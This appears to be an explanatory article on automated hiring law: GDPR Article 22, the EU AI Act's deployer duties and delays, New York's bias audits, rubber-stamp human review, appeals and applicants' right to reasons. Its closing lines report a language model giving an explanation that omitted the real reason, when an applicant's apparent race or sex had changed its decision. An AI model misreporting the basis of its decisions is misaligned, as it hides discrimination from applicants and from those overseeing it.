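The European Commission has proposed replacing the general ban in Article 22 with a more permissive rule. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary from a network of digital-rights groups, reports that an early draft of the member states' response dropped this change. The member states agreed on their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the package as a proposal on its page *Digitaler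 Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 remained in force.

Rules on automated decisions may not cover the simplest filters, since Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) doesn't count a kill question, which rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer, as a decision. On that view, an applicant rejected by a badly chosen question may have fewer rights than one rejected by a sophisticated model.

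The EU's AI Act doesn't ban fully automated hiring. It classes certain recruitment systems as high-risk, including those that screen or filter applications, as RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from an Austrian regulator, explains. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out what employers will have to do when they use such a system:

- put people in charge of overseeing it who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support
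- monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months
- make sure that any data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- tell applicants that they are using it on them.

Article 26 doesn't explicitly require the people in charge to look at every application. An employer could apparently meet its oversight duty while its software rejects applicants on its own, provided somebody competent oversees the system and can step in. The employer would still have to comply with the GDPR.

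These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated.

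Even then, the new duties will apply to systems already on the market or in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. The insurer could install a program in November 2027, leave its design alone and keep using it outside the new rules. Public authorities using such systems have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption gives private employers a reason to keep old software when a newer version might select applicants better.

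The same regulation should make bias easier to measure. In exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, it allows employers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

### Audits and lawsuits in the United States

New York City's Local Law 144 requires testing and notice, but it doesn't require a person to make the hiring decision. According to Wang and colleagues, an employer that uses a covered hiring tool must have it audited for bias and tell candidates how to request an alternative process. The city's rules don't require the employer to provide one, so an applicant can follow the instructions and still have the request refused.

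A bias audit was also the safeguard that job seekers valued least in Wang's experiment. That is understandable, because an audit compares groups and can't show whether the software misjudged the billing clerk. It can still reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see.

American employers also face lawsuits if their software discriminates. Wang and colleagues cite a federal age-discrimination case over automatic rejections, which iTutorGroup settled in 2023 for $365,000. A settlement that size would equal more than 14 years of the insurer's savings of $25,000 a year. Even a 7 percent chance of one each year would cancel the savings on average, before counting lawyers' fees. Recruiters can discriminate too, so the relevant figure is how much the software raises or lowers that risk. A single rule applied to every applicant can unlawfully reject hundreds of people for the same reason,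 and the records make this easier to prove.

These laws place quite different limits on an employer that wants software to decide alone:

| Law | Does it allow full automation? | What it requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Generally not, with exceptions | Human intervention and a way to contest the decision | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, hiring duties | Yes, under human oversight | Competent oversight, monitoring, records and notice | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
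| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes | Bias audit and notice | In force |
| US federal law on age discrimination | Yes | No unlawful discrimination, whoever or whatever decides | In force |

### A reviewer who approves everything

One objection to requiring a human reviewer is that an employer can comply on paper by having somebody approve whatever the software decides. Suppose the insurer's software rejects 950 applicants and a recruiter spends ten seconds confirming each rejection. At the $55 an hour used earlier, this costs about $145, compared with about $4,350 for spending five minutes on each application. The insurer can then show that a person was involved, but a ten-second check leaves the clerk almost no chance of a different result.

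Applicants may not notice the difference between a system in which AI only makes suggestions and one in which AI screens people first and a person decides among the rest. In Wang's experiment, they liked the second almost as much, with a gap of 3 points that didn't grow when the software made more mistakes. By having a person make the final decision, an employer can therefore gain most of the goodwill that the first system earns, even though nobody sees the applications that the software rejects.

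The AI Act requires human overseers to have competence and authority, to prevent empty oversight, but a competent person with full authority can still approve everything. A low number of overrides doesn't prove that the oversight is empty, because a reviewer of excellent software should rarely change anything. A better check would be to slip in 20 applications from people already known to do the job well, marked as rejections. If the reviewer confirms all 20 rejections, the review isn't protecting applicants.

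A right of appeal may protect applicants better for less money. If 5 percent of the insurer's 980 unsuccessful applicants appealed and a recruiter spent 20 minutes on each case, the appeals would take about 16 hours and cost about $900. The clerk could also explain in her appeal that hospital billing involves checking claims, giving the recruiter information the software didn't have. Without such information, a reviewer who changes good software's decisions can easily make them worse.

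The 5 percent is only a guess, and the people who appeal may not be the ones with the best case. If appeals work like applications in the Cologne experiment, overconfident people will appeal more than capable people who doubt themselves. The employer could reduce this problem by inviting everyone it rejects to appeal and asking them a specific question, such as whether the software missed any relevant experience.

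### Do employers owe applicants reasons?

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions by obscure algorithms without knowing the grounds for them. If the insurer tells the clerk only that it had many strong applicants, she has nothing to dispute. But once she knows that the software found no insurance experience and that nobody read her application, she can reply that her billing work is relevant.

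This argument about correcting mistakes also applies when the decision is accurate, because neither the applicant nor a court can know that it was accurate until they have seen the reasons. An accurate reason also helps an applicant who really isn't suitable. If she learns that she failed the test on reading claims, she can study for it or apply for different work, instead of sending another 25 applications that will fail for the same reason.

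An employer that affects someone's livelihood arguably has a moral duty to explain its decision even if the explanation isn't useful, just as a court gives reasons even when its verdict is right. Many job seekers seem to agree, since in Wang's experiment they valued an explanation about as much whatever the error rate. Their preference doesn't prove that employers have this duty. Recruiters have long rejected people without saying why, so anyone who would require explanations only for software decisions needs to justify the difference. One possible justification is scale, because an unexplained score may count against the same person at dozens of companies, while one recruiter's unexplained dislike affects the applicants she sees.

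The AI Act gives people a limited right to reasons. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system and affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that this right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide an explanation. It is unclear whether applicants can use it before December 2027, because the postponement doesn't mention the chapter that contains Article 86 but does delay the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

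Giving applicants reasons, like publishing the criteria, makes weak criteria such as keywords easier to game. The employer also has to know the real reason for the decision. With a simple points formula, the insurer could show the clerk her score on each item at almost no extra cost. A language model can write a more fluent explanation but may leave out the real reason. One did so when an applicant's apparent race or sex had changed its decision.
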